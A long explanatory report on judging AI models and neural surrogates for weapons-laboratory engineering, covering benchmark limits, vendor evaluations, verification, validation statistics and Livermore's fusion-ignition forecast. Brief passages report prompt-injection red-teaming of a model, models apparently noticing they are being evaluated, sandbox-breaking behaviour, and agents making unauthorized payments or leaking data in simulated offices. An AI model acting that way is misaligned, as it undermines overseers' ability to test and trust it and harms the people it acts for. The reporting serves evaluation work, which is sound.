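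Engineering tests have the same weakness when the standard cases are public. A language model that gives 3.6 mm for the shelf bracket may be reproducing a worked example, and it may fail when the bar tapers. A weapons laboratory can test for this better than most buyers because it holds problems and measurements that have never been public and so should not be in a vendor's training data. But few people can check a secret benchmark for broken tasks. OpenAI had three engineers review every problem in SWE-bench Verified, and a second audit still found flaws they had missed.

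### What an average score leaves out

Suppose the tasks are sound and no model has seen them. OpenAI launched Astra with scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. A buyer may infer from these scores that the model can handle work on a simple part such as a bracket.

An average says little about any one kind of task, and the limit is easy to work out. Let A be the average score and p the share of tasks that are of the critical kind. The score on the critical kind could be as low as

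1 − (1 − A) / p

or zero, if the formula gives a negative number. Take a benchmark of 1,000 stress problems on which a model scores 98%, so it gets 20 wrong. If 10% of the problems involve thin ribs, the model got at least 80% of those right. If only 2% do, there are 20 of them, and all 20 could be the ones it missed. If the benchmark has no thin ribs, the score puts no limit at all on how badly the model handles them. A bad batch of parts is unusual almost by definition, so it tends to fall where a benchmark has few examples or none.

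Scores also usually treat all wrong answers alike. If the true figure were 146 megapascals, answers of 152 and 15 would both count as misses, though the first would lead the engineer to reject a sound bracket and the second could lead her to accept almost any bracket.

Which of two models ranks higher can depend on the scoring rule. On the standard version of the health benchmark that OpenAI corrected, the older GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 and Astra 56.9. OpenAI then adjusted for the length of answers, because long ones have more chances to earn points, and Astra led by 58.3 to 56.5. The adjustment is sensible, and OpenAI publishes both sets of figures. Comparing products from different companies is harder because, as Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) point out in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, developers may report the same benchmark with different versions, tools or settings. Results also vary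 widely from one test to another. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reported that the best model scored only 54 on a test of factual recall and hallucination that runs from −100 to +100.

Launch announcements report individual successes as well as averages. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) claims that the company's model solved two open problems in black hole physics. One was a calculation for very small universes that physicists had left unfinished in 2003 because it was too laborious. Physicists can check the finished work, so this is reasonable evidence of what the model can do at its best. But the company chose which successes to announce, so they don't show how often the model fails on ordinary problems, which an engineer needs to know.

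### Outside evaluators and security certificates

Outside evaluators mostly look for danger. Gray Swan, a firm that attacks AI systems to test them, tested Astra with 1,810 attacks that hid instructions in material the model would read. Given 15 tries at each scenario, attackers succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. This finding is probably less useful to Los Alamos than to a bank, because a closed network gives outsiders fewer places to plant such instructions.

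The version that evaluators see may also differ from the one on sale. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's statement that METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, had received an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released model. Models also sometimes seem to recognize that they are being tested. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being evaluated more often than its other recent models, and that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

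The published evidence closest to laboratory work comes from a safety exercise in which expert teams used Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific tasks. Most participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without it, but no team's report has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic's card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing literature that is only shallowly relevant and overrating the novelty of small changes to existing work. A weapons designer would learn more from that passage than from the benchmark scores, though it concerns judgement and gives no figures for numerical error.

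Security certificates concern how carefully the vendor operates. For a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant examines a company's controls, such as limits on who can access customer data, either on one date or over a period of months. An optional part of the examination, called "processing integrity", covers whether the service processes data completely, accurately and as the company intends, but not whether a model's answers are correct. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets out how an organization should assign responsibility for AI and review its risks. FedRAMP is the US government's programme for vetting cloud services that agencies use for unclassified work. None of the three requires anyone to test the model's answers to physics questions.

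A buyer should also check which company a certificate covers. OpenAI sells Astra through Microsoft and Amazon as well as directly, and a certificate for a cloud host's service may leave out the model maker's offices, where the model was trained. The maker's security matters even to a laboratory that runs the model on its own machines, because someone could steal or sabotage the model before delivery. CSIS notes that OpenAI has reported intrusions aimed at details of its model designs. Once the model arrives, a laboratory official must still decide whether it may run on the classified network, whatever commercial certificates it has.

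### The model tested and the model installed

A vendor's evidence applies to one model with one set of settings. NNSA's administrator wrote in War on the Rocks that the laboratories' licence lets them run their commercial model with its built-in guardrails "specially configured for national security use cases". An industry team then spent most of a year at Los Alamos loading its model onto Venado. The laboratories therefore run a version that ordinary customers don't have, and tests of the public version may not cover it.

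How much this matters depends on what the company changed. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen requests and answers. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter screening for cybersecurity and biology. Help Net Security explains that when this screening blocks a request, an older model answers instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. A buyer may get an answer from a model it did not choose. On a closed network, the older model would be available only if the laboratory had installed it too.

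If the company only removed a filter, the underlying model is unchanged, and tests of the model without the filter should carry over. OpenAI ran many of its Astra tests without its production safeguards, and Anthropic did the same when it tested Opus 5.5 as an agent. Those results may apply better to a laboratory's copy than to the public product.

Companies also train safeguards into the model. OpenAI trained Astra so that its threshold for refusing can shift, and makes it more cautious with users flagged as high-risk. If a vendor retrained its model to answer questions that the public version refuses, the model's weights would change, and any published result might be different for the retrained version. Outsiders cannot tell which method the laboratories' vendor used.

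Instructions alone can change a model's test results substantially. OpenAI tested its models in simulated offices where a careless agent could do damage. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorized payment or a data leak, in 18.8% of cases. When OpenAI gave it a written policy on when to ask the user first, that rate fell to 8.0%, and the rate for unauthorized transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. An approval file that used the 8.0% figure for Sol running without the policy would understate the risk by more than half. The policy made much less difference to Astra, whose overall rate went from 3.4% to 3.0%.

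A laboratory can ask its vendor for a written list of differences between the model used in the published tests and the one delivered. The list should cover any retraining and any changes to the screening programs, standing instructions, reasoning setting and connected tools. The laboratory can then rerun some of the published tests on its installed copy. Matching scores would suggest that the rest of the published evidence applies too, though less surely for subjects on which the vendor deliberately changed the model's behavior. If the scores differ, the laboratory has to find out why before relying on any of the published evidence.

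### What a large public adds

Public use of a model provides evidence that use on a closed network can't. Suppose a fault appears once in 10,000 requests. A laboratory team that makes 2,000 requests has about an 18% chance of seeing it, while a public service that handles a million requests a day would produce it about 100 times daily. OpenAI built its hallucination test from conversations that users had flagged, and its hardest safety tests also came from real use.

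Some customers are experts who can check a model's output themselves. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has used successive Claude models to look for security flaws in it. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said in a statement carried in Help Net Security's report on the launch that each round had left fewer and subtler bugs, and that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the previous version's discovery figures. The doubling calls for some caution, because the endorsement comes from a customer that works closely with Anthropic. Still, engineers can confirm or dismiss a reported bug, so such customers provide real evidence about accuracy, at least for software.

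The public can also scrutinize the tests. Artificial Analysis could drop SWE-bench Pro, and OpenAI could audit it, because anyone could read the tasks. Developers can also fix problems quickly. Anthropic's earlier screening blocked many requests, but in early testing the November version of Fable blocked about 55% fewer than its predecessor from around the start of September. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust.

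This evidence is most useful for faults that someone notices. Millions of customers can establish that a model rarely crashes or invents a legal case, but hardly any of them will load a bracket until it bends to check a stress value the model gave.

A laboratory that freezes its copy of a model also stops receiving fixes. OpenAI checks every external request in which Astra uses tools for signs of misbehaviour, but it cannot do this on a machine with no outside connection. If each new version takes months to load, the laboratory may also be running a model whose faults are already public knowledge. It would be sensible to have one person collect public reports of faults in the installed version and pass them to its users.

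## Checking that a learned model computes correctly

The vendor's documents don't state how large the error in a calculated stress may be, so anyone who relies on that stress has to measure the error. Engineers have done this for conventional physics codes for decades through code verification and then solution verification, two of the six elements on Sandia's maturity scale. A learned model needs both, but the usual methods depend on mathematical guarantees that neural networks rarely have.

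### How engineers verify a physics code

Code verification requires a problem with a known answer. The shelf bracket had a textbook formula, but most of the equations that physics codes solve have no such formula. Engineers therefore use the method of manufactured solutions. They choose an answer, work out which loads or heat sources would produce it, give those to the code and check whether it returns the answer they chose.

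A metal rod runs from x = 0 to x = 1, with both ends held at zero degrees and a heater along its length. In suitable units the temperature u obeys −u″ = f, where u″ is the second derivative of u and f is the strength of the heating. The engineer chooses the solution u = sin(πx), which peaks at 1. Differentiating twice gives f = π² sin(πx), and she feeds that heating to the program. A standard method that divides the rod into 10 pieces puts the peak 0.83% too high. With 20 pieces the error is 0.21%, and with 40 it is 0.05%. The error falls about fourfold each time she doubles the number of pieces, as the theory of this method predicts.

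Suppose a typing mistake makes all the heating 1% too strong. The errors become 1.83%, 1.21% and 1.05%. The first could be mistaken for ordinary numerical error on a coarse grid, but the errors level off near 1% instead of continuing to shrink, which reveals the mistake.

In a real problem she doesn't know the answer, so solution verification relies on the trend. As NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence* explains, the engineer repeats the simulation on two or more successively finer grids, and the error should approach zero apart from rounding. If f(h) is the result with elements of size h, and f₀ is the value it approaches as the elements shrink, then

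f(h) ≈ f₀ + C hᵖ

where C is a constant and p is the order of accuracy. Suppose three meshes, each finer than the last by a factor r, give the results f₃ (coarse), f₂ (medium) and f₁ (fine). Then

p = ln(|f₂ − f₃| / |f₁ − f₂|) / ln r

remaining error ≈ (f₁ − f₂) / (rᵖ − 1)

Suppose the engineer runs the full code on the thin-ribbed bracket, whose stress must stay below 150 megapascals. The table shows two invented outcomes that differ only on the finest mesh.

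| | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest stress, 4 mm elements | 140 | 140 |
| Highest stress, 2 mm elements | 146 | 146 |
| Highest stress, 1 mm elements | 147.5 | 149 |
| Observed order p | 2 | 1 |
| Estimated remaining error | 0.5 | 3 |
| Extrapolated stress | 148 | 152 |

In outcome B, every run gives a stress below the limit, but the trend points to a stress above it. If the differences did not shrink at all, as happens at a perfectly sharp inner corner in the model, the formula would give no estimate and she would have to change the model's geometry.

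The extrapolated error is itself uncertain. According to the online calculator *Discretisation uncertainty estimator*, flow codes with a theoretical order of accuracy of two often have a considerably different order in practice, and the raw error estimate gives only 50% coverage. Most methods enlarge the estimate to aim for 95%. The usual method is the Grid Convergence Index, which Roache proposed in *Perspective* so that engineers would report refinement studies uniformly. A safety factor of 1.25 would raise the 0.5 megapascals in outcome A to about 0.6.

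### What a converging answer can hide

Choosing the safety factor takes judgement. Dovelos (2026), in *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers*, tested the grid convergence index on a model of a heart-treatment electrode whose electrical impedance he had already established as about 93.95 ohms. He ran the model in a widely used simulation package and, as a typical user might, did not refine the mesh near the electrode's edge. The observed order of convergence was 1.09, well below the theoretical order. Roache reserves a safety factor of 1.25 for cases where the two orders agree, and the uncertainty band calculated with that factor narrowly missed the true value. The band calculated with Roache's more cautious factor of 3 contained it.

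In the second, more worrying experiment, Dovelos put five plausible one-line bugs into a correct solver, one at a time. One left a boundary insulated that should have been grounded, which gave an impedance of 94.16 ohms, about 0.2% off. Another swapped the conductivities of tissue and blood and gave 136.7 ohms. All five versions converged smoothly as he refined the mesh, so the mesh study missed the bugs. It compares a solver's results only with its own results on other meshes. A manufactured solution would not necessarily catch a wrong boundary either, since the engineer sets up that test separately from the real problem.

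Dovelos caught all five bugs with an independent checking program that takes the solver's output and a written specification of the problem, and computes guaranteed limits on the true answer. He calls the bugs a case study, too few for statistics. The method also requires a linear problem that doesn't change with time, so it does not apply directly to a weapons code that couples several kinds of physics. A simpler lesson does apply to such a code, which is that someone other than the analyst should compare the input file with the written problem before anyone studies convergence.

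### Why the routine breaks for a neural network

Jakeman and colleagues point out that these steps are hard to apply to a learned model because usually nobody knows how fast its error ought to fall. The engineer with the rod recognized the 1% floor as a bug because in theory the error should have fallen fourfold each time. With a neural network, the same floor might be a bug or the best the network can do with these data.

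There is also no standard way to refine a learned model. A mesh has one obvious control, the size of its elements. A network's builder can add data, widen the layers, add layers or train for longer, and improvement in one direction doesn't guarantee improvement in another. *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (2026) gives an example from simulations of a collapsing star. Its 2.74 million training records all came from one star model, and a sweep over nine designs selected a network of 1.8 million parameters. A network of 6.3 million did worse. The sweep suggested that data limited accuracy more than network size did, but getting that evidence took nine training runs.

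A third difficulty is that training can settle in a local optimum, a set of weights that no small change improves even though better sets exist. Two training runs on the same data can therefore produce different models, whereas a conventional solver run twice on the same mesh should give nearly the same answer.

A surrogate can also have a low average error and still get the quantity that matters badly wrong. One of Dovelos's surrogates, a neural operator (a network that predicts a whole field at once), had a median error of 0.36 millivolts across the grid points in a test inside its training range. The impedance computed from its voltages was 98 to 99% too low. Impedance depends on how voltage changes between neighbouring points, and tiny voltage errors across very thin cells implied enormous electric fields. Stress likewise depends on differences in movement between neighbouring points,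 so a surrogate that predicts a bracket's deformation very accurately may still get the stress badly wrong, and the team should test the stress itself.

### Tests that replace the mesh study

Sandia's maturity scale allows other methods. According to Goode and colleagues, an assessor asks whether the team's work meets the requirement and does not insist on a particular technique. Jakeman and colleagues propose several substitutes.

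The closest equivalent of a manufactured solution is to train a network to reproduce a known artificial one. The team takes a network of the same design as the model, fills it with random weights and uses it to generate training data. It then trains a fresh network on those data. The fresh network can in principle match the first exactly, because they share a design, so its error should become very small as the data grow. If it doesn't, the fault lies in the training program, the optimizer or the amount of data, not the physics. The team should compare the two networks' outputs rather than their weights, since different weights can produce the same outputs.

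A successful recovery shows that training can work, but not that it worked on the real data. To check that, the team needs test data that played no part in training or in choosing the design. It also retrains the model on different samples and from different random starting weights. Suppose five trainings predict 141, 144, 146, 149 and 153 megapascals for the thin-ribbed bracket. The spread shows that the prediction depends partly on the random choice of samples and starting weights, which a single training would not have revealed. Five predictions that agreed closely could still all be wrong, because networks trained on similar data can share the same error.

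### A worked example

For example, a team might train a surrogate on 1,000 simulation runs, then 4,000, then 16,000, and measure its average error each time on the same independent test runs.

| Training runs | Measured error | Error at a square-root rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% | 4% |
| 4,000 | 2% | 2% |
| 16,000 | 1.9% | 1% |

The square-root rate means that error falls in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of runs, so four times the data halves the error. It is a common statistical benchmark, but no theorem guarantees it for this network. The first increase in runs matches the rate exactly. If the team had stopped there, it might have promised its managers an error of 1% after another 12,000 runs. Those runs reduced the error by only a tenth of a percentage point, so something other than the number of runs probably limits it now.

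The team should first check that the pattern is real by retraining at each size with several samples and seeds. If the 2% was a lucky result and the typical error at 4,000 runs is 2.8%, the error falls steadily but more slowly, from 4% to 2.8% to 1.9%. At that rate, getting from 1.9% to 1% would take about 11 times as many runs. If the repeated trainings confirm the levelling off, more runs of the same kind would probably be wasted.

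Next the team compares the errors on the test and training runs. If the network fits the training data to 0.3%, it has enough capacity, and the extra runs may nearly duplicate earlier ones or miss the region where the test cases lie. If the network fits the training data only to 1.9%, the team can try a larger network and a different optimizer setting. If neither helps, the data may be at fault. Rerunning 20 of the training cases on a finer mesh would show whether numerical error shifts the results irregularly by about 2%. If it does, the surrogate can hardly do better than that.

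Numerical error that is the same in every run is harder to find. If the full code's results are always 2 megapascals too low, the surrogate learns that bias and the test runs share it, so the measured error looks excellent. Rerunning a sample of the training runs on a finer mesh can expose the bias. If the use only requires accuracy within 3% and the test runs represent that use, the model was already good enough at 4,000 runs and the team can stop there.

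### Checking the training data

Acquesta holds that the credibility of any learned model depends on the credibility of its data. For simulated data, much of the checking is ordinary solution verification on a sample of the runs. The team should also look for mixed units, results from different versions of the code, and crashed runs that left plausible numbers behind. It then compares the range of each input in the data with the range in the intended use. The bracket team would find from this comparison that none of its 400 shapes had thin ribs.

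Checking the range of each input separately can mislead, because a shape may combine an ordinary thickness with an ordinary length that never occurred together in training. Ray, Barone and colleagues at Sandia developed a better check in *Verification of Data-Driven Models of Physical Phenomena using Interpretable Approximation*. They studied a network that supplies the effect of turbulence to a simulation of average fluid flow, because such networks "tend to fail unpredictably" and engineers therefore did not use them in mission-critical simulations. They identified which kinds of turbulence the training data contained and, for a jet striking a surface, marked exactly where the network was working outside those data. The network could stay within its training data in most of the flow and extrapolate in one corner, which a single approval for "jets" would miss. They also compared explanations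 of the network with approximate turbulence theory.

Measured data also contain noise. In the project on ageing devices that Sandia National Laboratories described in 2021, the team planned to examine the statistics of the test signals, find which features best separated the classes of device, and split the uncertainty in the predictions into aleatory and epistemic parts.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) calls many of its critical applications "high regret" because a faulty decision can endanger people or cost a great deal. Its researchers built a method called PRoFILE, which adds a second model that estimates how wrong the first one is. LLNL reports that this loss estimator accurately detects shifts between the training and validation data. It could flag the thin-ribbed bracket for a full run, but the estimator is also a learned model, so the team would have to test it on shapes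 known to be unusual before trusting a prediction because it wasn't flagged.

### Building physics into the model

Physics-informed learning means using known physical laws in training, so that the model doesn't have to discover them from data. In the common version, the training program minimizes

total error = data mismatch + λ × equation mismatch

where the second term measures how far the output departs from the governing equation at chosen points, and λ sets how much that counts. Other designs build a law into the network's structure so that every output obeys it exactly.

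Combining physics with machine learning appeals to the weapons laboratories because physics can make up for scarce data. Oldfield described a Sandia project on polymer foams and 3D-printed metals. Traditional formulas for how these materials deform had errors too large for nuclear weapons work, while purely learned models needed more data than the experiments supplied. The team kept the traditional formula and trained a network to correct its errors. According to the presentation, this preserves the physical constraints and needs less data. In the one example plotted, the corrected model is closer to the measurements. The presentation gives no error figure for conditions outside those measured.

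An exact constraint guarantees only the property it enforces. For example, doubling the load on a steel bracket doubles the stress until the steel starts to bend permanently. A surrogate that reads 10% low at every load still satisfies this rule, and it would keep satisfying it at higher loads where the rule no longer holds. The neural operator that got the impedance 98% wrong had exactly the right voltages on its boundaries. The λ version gives a weaker guarantee, because training makes the equation mismatch small only at the points it samples, and a small mismatch can still leave a large error in the answer.

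*Can We Formally Verify Neural PDE Surrogates?* (Baheri and Laguna Peralta, 2026), by a Livermore scientist and a university colleague, tests whether trained networks obey a physical law. They trained ten very small networks to predict how a substance drifts, spreads and decays along a line, then checked whether the predicted total amount could increase, which the law forbids. Once training has fixed the weights, each network is built from straight-line functions, so a logic solver can search a continuous range of inputs, whereas ordinary testing samples a few points. The solver found violations in all ten networks. In seven of them, its worst case was more severe than any found with 5,000 random inputs or a guided search.

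Unlike sampling, the solver can also prove that no violation exists. It proved for two of the networks that no allowed input yields a negative concentration, found counterexamples for five and ran out of time on three. The guided search takes less computation and found negative outputs in those three as well, so a laboratory should try it first. The networks had at most 117 parameters and the researchers trained only the last layer, so the ten violations are weak evidence about a full-size surrogate. The method cannot yet handle a network of practical size, which would need matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 or larger.

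### Testing the software

Some faults lie in the program around the model, and more training won't fix them. Level 1 of code verification on Sandia's maturity scale already requires a team to manage its software by set procedures. The team must also run unit tests, which check one small piece at a time, and regression tests, which repeat old cases after every change. According to Sandia News, the team that adapted the scale for learned models has tried it on a range of prototype examples.

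Some bugs are specific to surrogates. Before training, a team usually rescales each input, for example by mapping rib thickness onto the range from 0 to 1. If the program that later runs the surrogate uses different limits, the network receives the wrong thickness and still returns a believable stress. The simplest safeguard is to run ten saved shapes through the installed surrogate and compare the answers with those recorded at the end of training. *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* stresses this kind of check, because without it nobody could interpret the measured differences between configurations. Baheri and Laguna Peralta compared their rewritten network with the original on random inputs, and the largest discrepancy was below 10⁻¹⁵.

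The team should also save the data, settings, software versions and random seeds so that a colleague can repeat the training. The results may not match exactly, because graphics processors can add numbers in a different order from run to run, so the team needs to state how much difference is acceptable. *Assessment of Data-Management Infrastructure Needs for Production Use of Advanced Machine Learning* (Allan, Oldfield and colleagues, 2023) treats storage of this material as a problem shared by the three weapons laboratories.

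### The 16 recommendations by stage

Jakeman and colleagues place these checks in a longer sequence that runs from before training until well after the first use. The right-hand column applies that sequence to the bracket surrogate.

| Stage | What they ask of the modeller | For the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the problem | State the purpose and what is already known; separate the conditions for checking, tuning, validating and using the model; choose the quantities to predict; choose and document the type of model | Predict the highest stress, and record that thin ribs lie outside the training shapes |
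| Verification | Test the code on idealized problems; estimate the solution's accuracy on realistic ones | Recover an artificial network, then test on unseen runs and retrain several times |
| Validation | Tune with uncertainty in mind; compare with measurements against the accuracy the use needs; estimate the uncertainty of predictions | Load real brackets |
| Building credibility throughout | Document the data and how the team processed them; study the effect of changing them; record training settings; test the software and make results reproducible; compare with other models; explain the predictions | Keep the 400 runs and their history, and try a simple formula as a rival |

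Comparing the learned model with a simpler rival takes little work but is easy to skip. If ordinary interpolation between the 400 shapes is also within 3%, the team could use it instead and have far less to verify. In *Leveraging interpolation models and error bounds for verifiable scientific machine learning*, Chang, Gillette and Maulik propose combining the rigorous error bounds of classical interpolation, which are often hard to compute in practice, with statistical methods, which are easy to use but often rest on speculative assumptions.

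These recommendations are expert advice, and following them does not certify a model. GW Engineering's *New Research Outlines Recommendations for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (2026) reports that the paper was published in *Machine Learning: Science and Technology*. Physics codes have had published standards for longer. According to an abstract in the conference session *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models*, the practice of establishing the credibility of surrogates still needs significant development by comparison.

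### How this differs from the usual commercial test

Commercial teams normally test a learned model by setting aside a random share of their data, training on the rest and reporting the error on the share they set aside. *Testing and Evaluation of Data Analytic Approaches* (2023), written for nuclear inspectors, describes this as the classical procedure in their field. The test is sound when future cases will resemble past ones. A shop that predicts next week's orders can also compare its forecast with the actual orders a week later.

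Even then, choosing test cases at random can make a model look more accurate than it is. In a simulation that records its state many times a second, neighbouring records are almost identical, so a random split puts near copies of the test cases into the training set. The star-collapse surrogate was tested on whole blocks of consecutive records kept out of training, which avoided this problem. For brackets, the equivalent is to keep all variants of one basic shape on the same side of the split.

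Testing a learned model on held-out cases offers little protection when the model is used in unfamiliar conditions. Dovelos used held-out cases to set error bars that should contain the true impedance 90% of the time. The error bars contained it in 17 of 18 tests within the surrogates' training range, but in none of the 14 outside it. His independent checker gave correct upper and lower limits in all 32 tests, but outside the training range those limits were up to 25% apart, which might be too wide to settle a decision.

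The bracket team can make its held-out test harder with almost no extra work by setting aside the 40 shapes with the thinnest ribs, instead of 40 at random, and training on the other 360. If the error on those 40 jumps from 3% to 12%, the team knows not to use the surrogate to judge the supplier's bad batch. If the error stays at 3%, that is encouraging for ribs slightly thinner than those in the training set, but the batch's ribs are thinner than those of all 400 shapes, so it still needs its own run of the full code.

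## Testing predictions against experiments when data are scarce

Validation compares a model's predictions with physical measurements. For the thin-ribbed bracket, this requires a load test, because running the full code shows only what the code predicts, not how the steel behaves. Jakeman and colleagues insist that the measurements be independent, which excludes any data used to train or later calibrate the model. Calibration means adjusting a model's uncertain inputs until its output matches observations of a particular system. For the Greenland glacier, training sets the network's weights from simulations, and calibration then finds the friction under the ice that best reproduces the measured surface speeds.

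### The four domains

Jakeman and colleagues call the conditions for checking, tuning, validating and using a model its verification, calibration, validation and application domains. A team can't reuse a calibration measurement for validation.

The shelf bracket shows why tuning and judging need separate measurements. The program predicted a droop of 3.6 mm, but the gauge read 4.4 mm. The engineer can close that gap in two ways. She can assume the wall fixing turns slightly, which adds F L² / k to the droop, and set its stiffness k to 22,500 newton-metres per radian. Or she can assume a rigid wall and steel that is 18% less stiff than the textbook value. Both versions give 4.4 mm, so the first reading can't show which is right.

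For a bar 50 cm long under the same load, the version with the turning wall predicts a droop of 18.9 mm, and the version with the softer steel predicts 20.4 mm. A second test at that length would easily distinguish them. If she had tuned the model to both readings, she would have no reading left to check it against.

Experimental records for testing predictions are often scarce. *Decomposition-Guided Diffusion Language Models for Inertial Confinement Fusion Prediction* (2026), which applies a language model to laser fusion, comes with a benchmark of 50,000 simulations and 232 experimental shots. That is many experiments by the standards of a weapons laboratory, but the benchmark still has more than 200 simulations for each one.

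### Why a random sample flatters the model

Machine-learning teams often use "validation" for a test on a random share of their own data. Cross-validation repeats the split until every record has been in the test share. Jakeman and colleagues distinguish such tests from validation proper because they estimate accuracy only on data like the training data. Anderson, Stewart and colleagues (2023), in *Testing and Evaluation of Data Analytic Approaches for Nonproliferation*, found the same weakness in work on detecting nuclear proliferation. Cross-validation does not solve that field's problems of sparse real data, rare events of interest and non-random errors.

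Suppose the bracket team holds back 200 random shapes and counts a miss whenever the surrogate is more than 3% out. Of these, 190 have ordinary ribs and produce 2 misses. The other 10 have ribs near the thin end of the training range and also produce 2 misses. The team reports a miss rate of 4 in 200, or 2%. But if 60% of the brackets awaiting a decision have ribs near the thin end, the expected rate is

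0.4 × (2/190) + 0.6 × (2/10) ≈ 12%

This correction is called re-weighting. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) applies it by comparing how often each class of case appears in the test with how often it should appear in use. An uncertain rate for one class can make the corrected result uncertain, and here most of the 12% comes from ten shapes. With 2 misses in 10, the true miss rate for thin ribs could be as high as 51% at the usual 95% confidence. Re-weighting can't cover brackets like the supplier's bad batch, because the test contains none.

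### How many tests a failure rate needs

Suppose a tool passes every one of n independent tests. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the same limit for small medical trials in which no patient has the side effect doctors are watching for. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the test counts in the last three rows below.

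| Tests, all passed | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If a tool's failure rate were above 26%, the chance of it passing ten tests in a row would be less than one in twenty. Ten passes therefore put an upper limit of 26% on the failure rate at 95% confidence, though the tool may never fail. For more than about 30 tests without a failure, 3/n is a good approximation of this limit, where n is the number of tests. On this arithmetic alone, the two successful drops of the Aires Tide vehicle would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 78%.

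The formula assumes that the tests are independent and drawn from the conditions of real use. Ten brackets cut from one sheet of steel share any defects in that sheet, so they count as fewer than ten independent tests. The formula also assumes no failures. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* covers the more common case in which the tool fails occasionally, at about half the allowed rate. Its formula requires roughly 7,700 tests to show that such a tool meets a 0.1% limit on failures.

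An online service with a million requests a day handles 2,995 in under five minutes. These requests count as tests only if someone learns whether each answer was right, as a company that predicts delivery times does within days. But according to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), showing by sampling alone that a program fails no more than once in a billion runs takes about three billion runs without a failure, or more than eight years at a million a day.

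The same paper shows how proof can reduce the number of runs needed. If the team can prove by logical analysis that the program is correct on all but a small region of its inputs, it needs to sample only that region. If the region holds 0.1% of the cases, the program can fail there once in a million runs and still meet the overall limit, so about three million runs are enough. Such a proof can establish that the program agrees with its specification, but not that the specification describes real steel.

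The same distinction applies to the bracket team. It could compare its surrogate with the full code on 2,995 new shapes, at six hours each, in two or three days on a supercomputer that runs 300 at a time. If the surrogate passed every comparison, the team could bound how often it disagrees with the code. To bound how often it disagrees with physical brackets, the team would need 2,995 load tests, which is infeasible for anything expensive.

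Engineers can partly make up for having few tests by measuring the size of each error instead of counting passes and failures. Suppose the team loads ten brackets and finds that the surrogate's errors average zero, with a standard deviation of 1%. If the errors follow a bell curve, standard statistical tables give 95% confidence that the surrogate understates the stress by no more than 4% for 99% of such brackets. If the team recorded only passes and failures, ten passes out of ten would show, at the same confidence, only that the success rate is at least 74%. This improvement depends on the bell curve, however, and ten tests provide almost no evidence about whether the errors follow it in the tails.

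A few tests are much better at exposing gross faults than at showing that a model is reliable. If a model is badly wrong in half of the cases it will be used for, four independent tests will include at least one failure 94% of the time. A handful of experiments is therefore worth having, provided nobody presents it as proof that failures are rare.

### The forecast of fusion ignition

The best-documented case of a weapons laboratory using machine learning to forecast an experiment comes from the National Ignition Facility, a laser at Livermore. Its beams heat a small metal cylinder, and the resulting X-rays crush a capsule of hydrogen fuel. The National Academy of Sciences defines ignition as the fuel releasing more energy than the laser delivers. In August 2021 a shot released 1.35 megajoules, short of the roughly 1.9 delivered. Repeat shots showed that the design was extremely sensitive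 to small flaws.

For the December 2022 fusion experiment, designers raised the laser energy to 2.05 megajoules and thickened the capsule. FedScoop's *Machine-learning models predicted ignition in fusion breakthrough experiment* reported that they used traditional methods for the design and machine learning only to predict the result. The prediction therefore tested the model on a design chosen without it.

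Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion*, set out how Livermore made the forecast:

1. The team ran about 30,000 simulations of the capsule, varying eight inputs such as the unevenness of the squeeze and the mixing of capsule material into the fuel.
2. It trained a neural network on them as a surrogate, because the next step needs about a million evaluations.
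3. For the August 2021 shot and its repeats, it used Bayesian inference, which starts from a range of possible inputs and keeps those that would explain the measurements. This gave the likely flaws in each shot.
4. It combined the shots into one statistical description of how flaws vary from shot to shot.
5. It ran a few dozen simulations of the new design, adjusted the network to fit them, and fed in the flaws from the old design to get a range of likely energy yields.

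The fourth step has the least data behind it. The slides list four shots, the original and three repeats. If all eight inputs vary and may be correlated, describing them takes 44 numbers (eight averages and 36 variances and correlations), but four shots with seven measurements each provide only 28. The team had to fill the gap with prior judgement. The fifth step adds the assumption that flaws in the new design would follow nearly the same pattern as in the old. According to the abstract *Predicting N221204 observables from an ensemble of N210808 simulations*, the team modified the pattern slightly for the new design.

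Kustowski and colleagues estimated a 48% chance of ignition for the new design and 7% for the older one. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition* gives 50.2% and 17.3%, and reports that the team showed its graphs to the laboratory's leaders a few days before the shot. On 5 December the fuel released 3.15 megajoules. Livermore's director, Kim Budil, told reporters the following week that the forecast had been "better than 50%".

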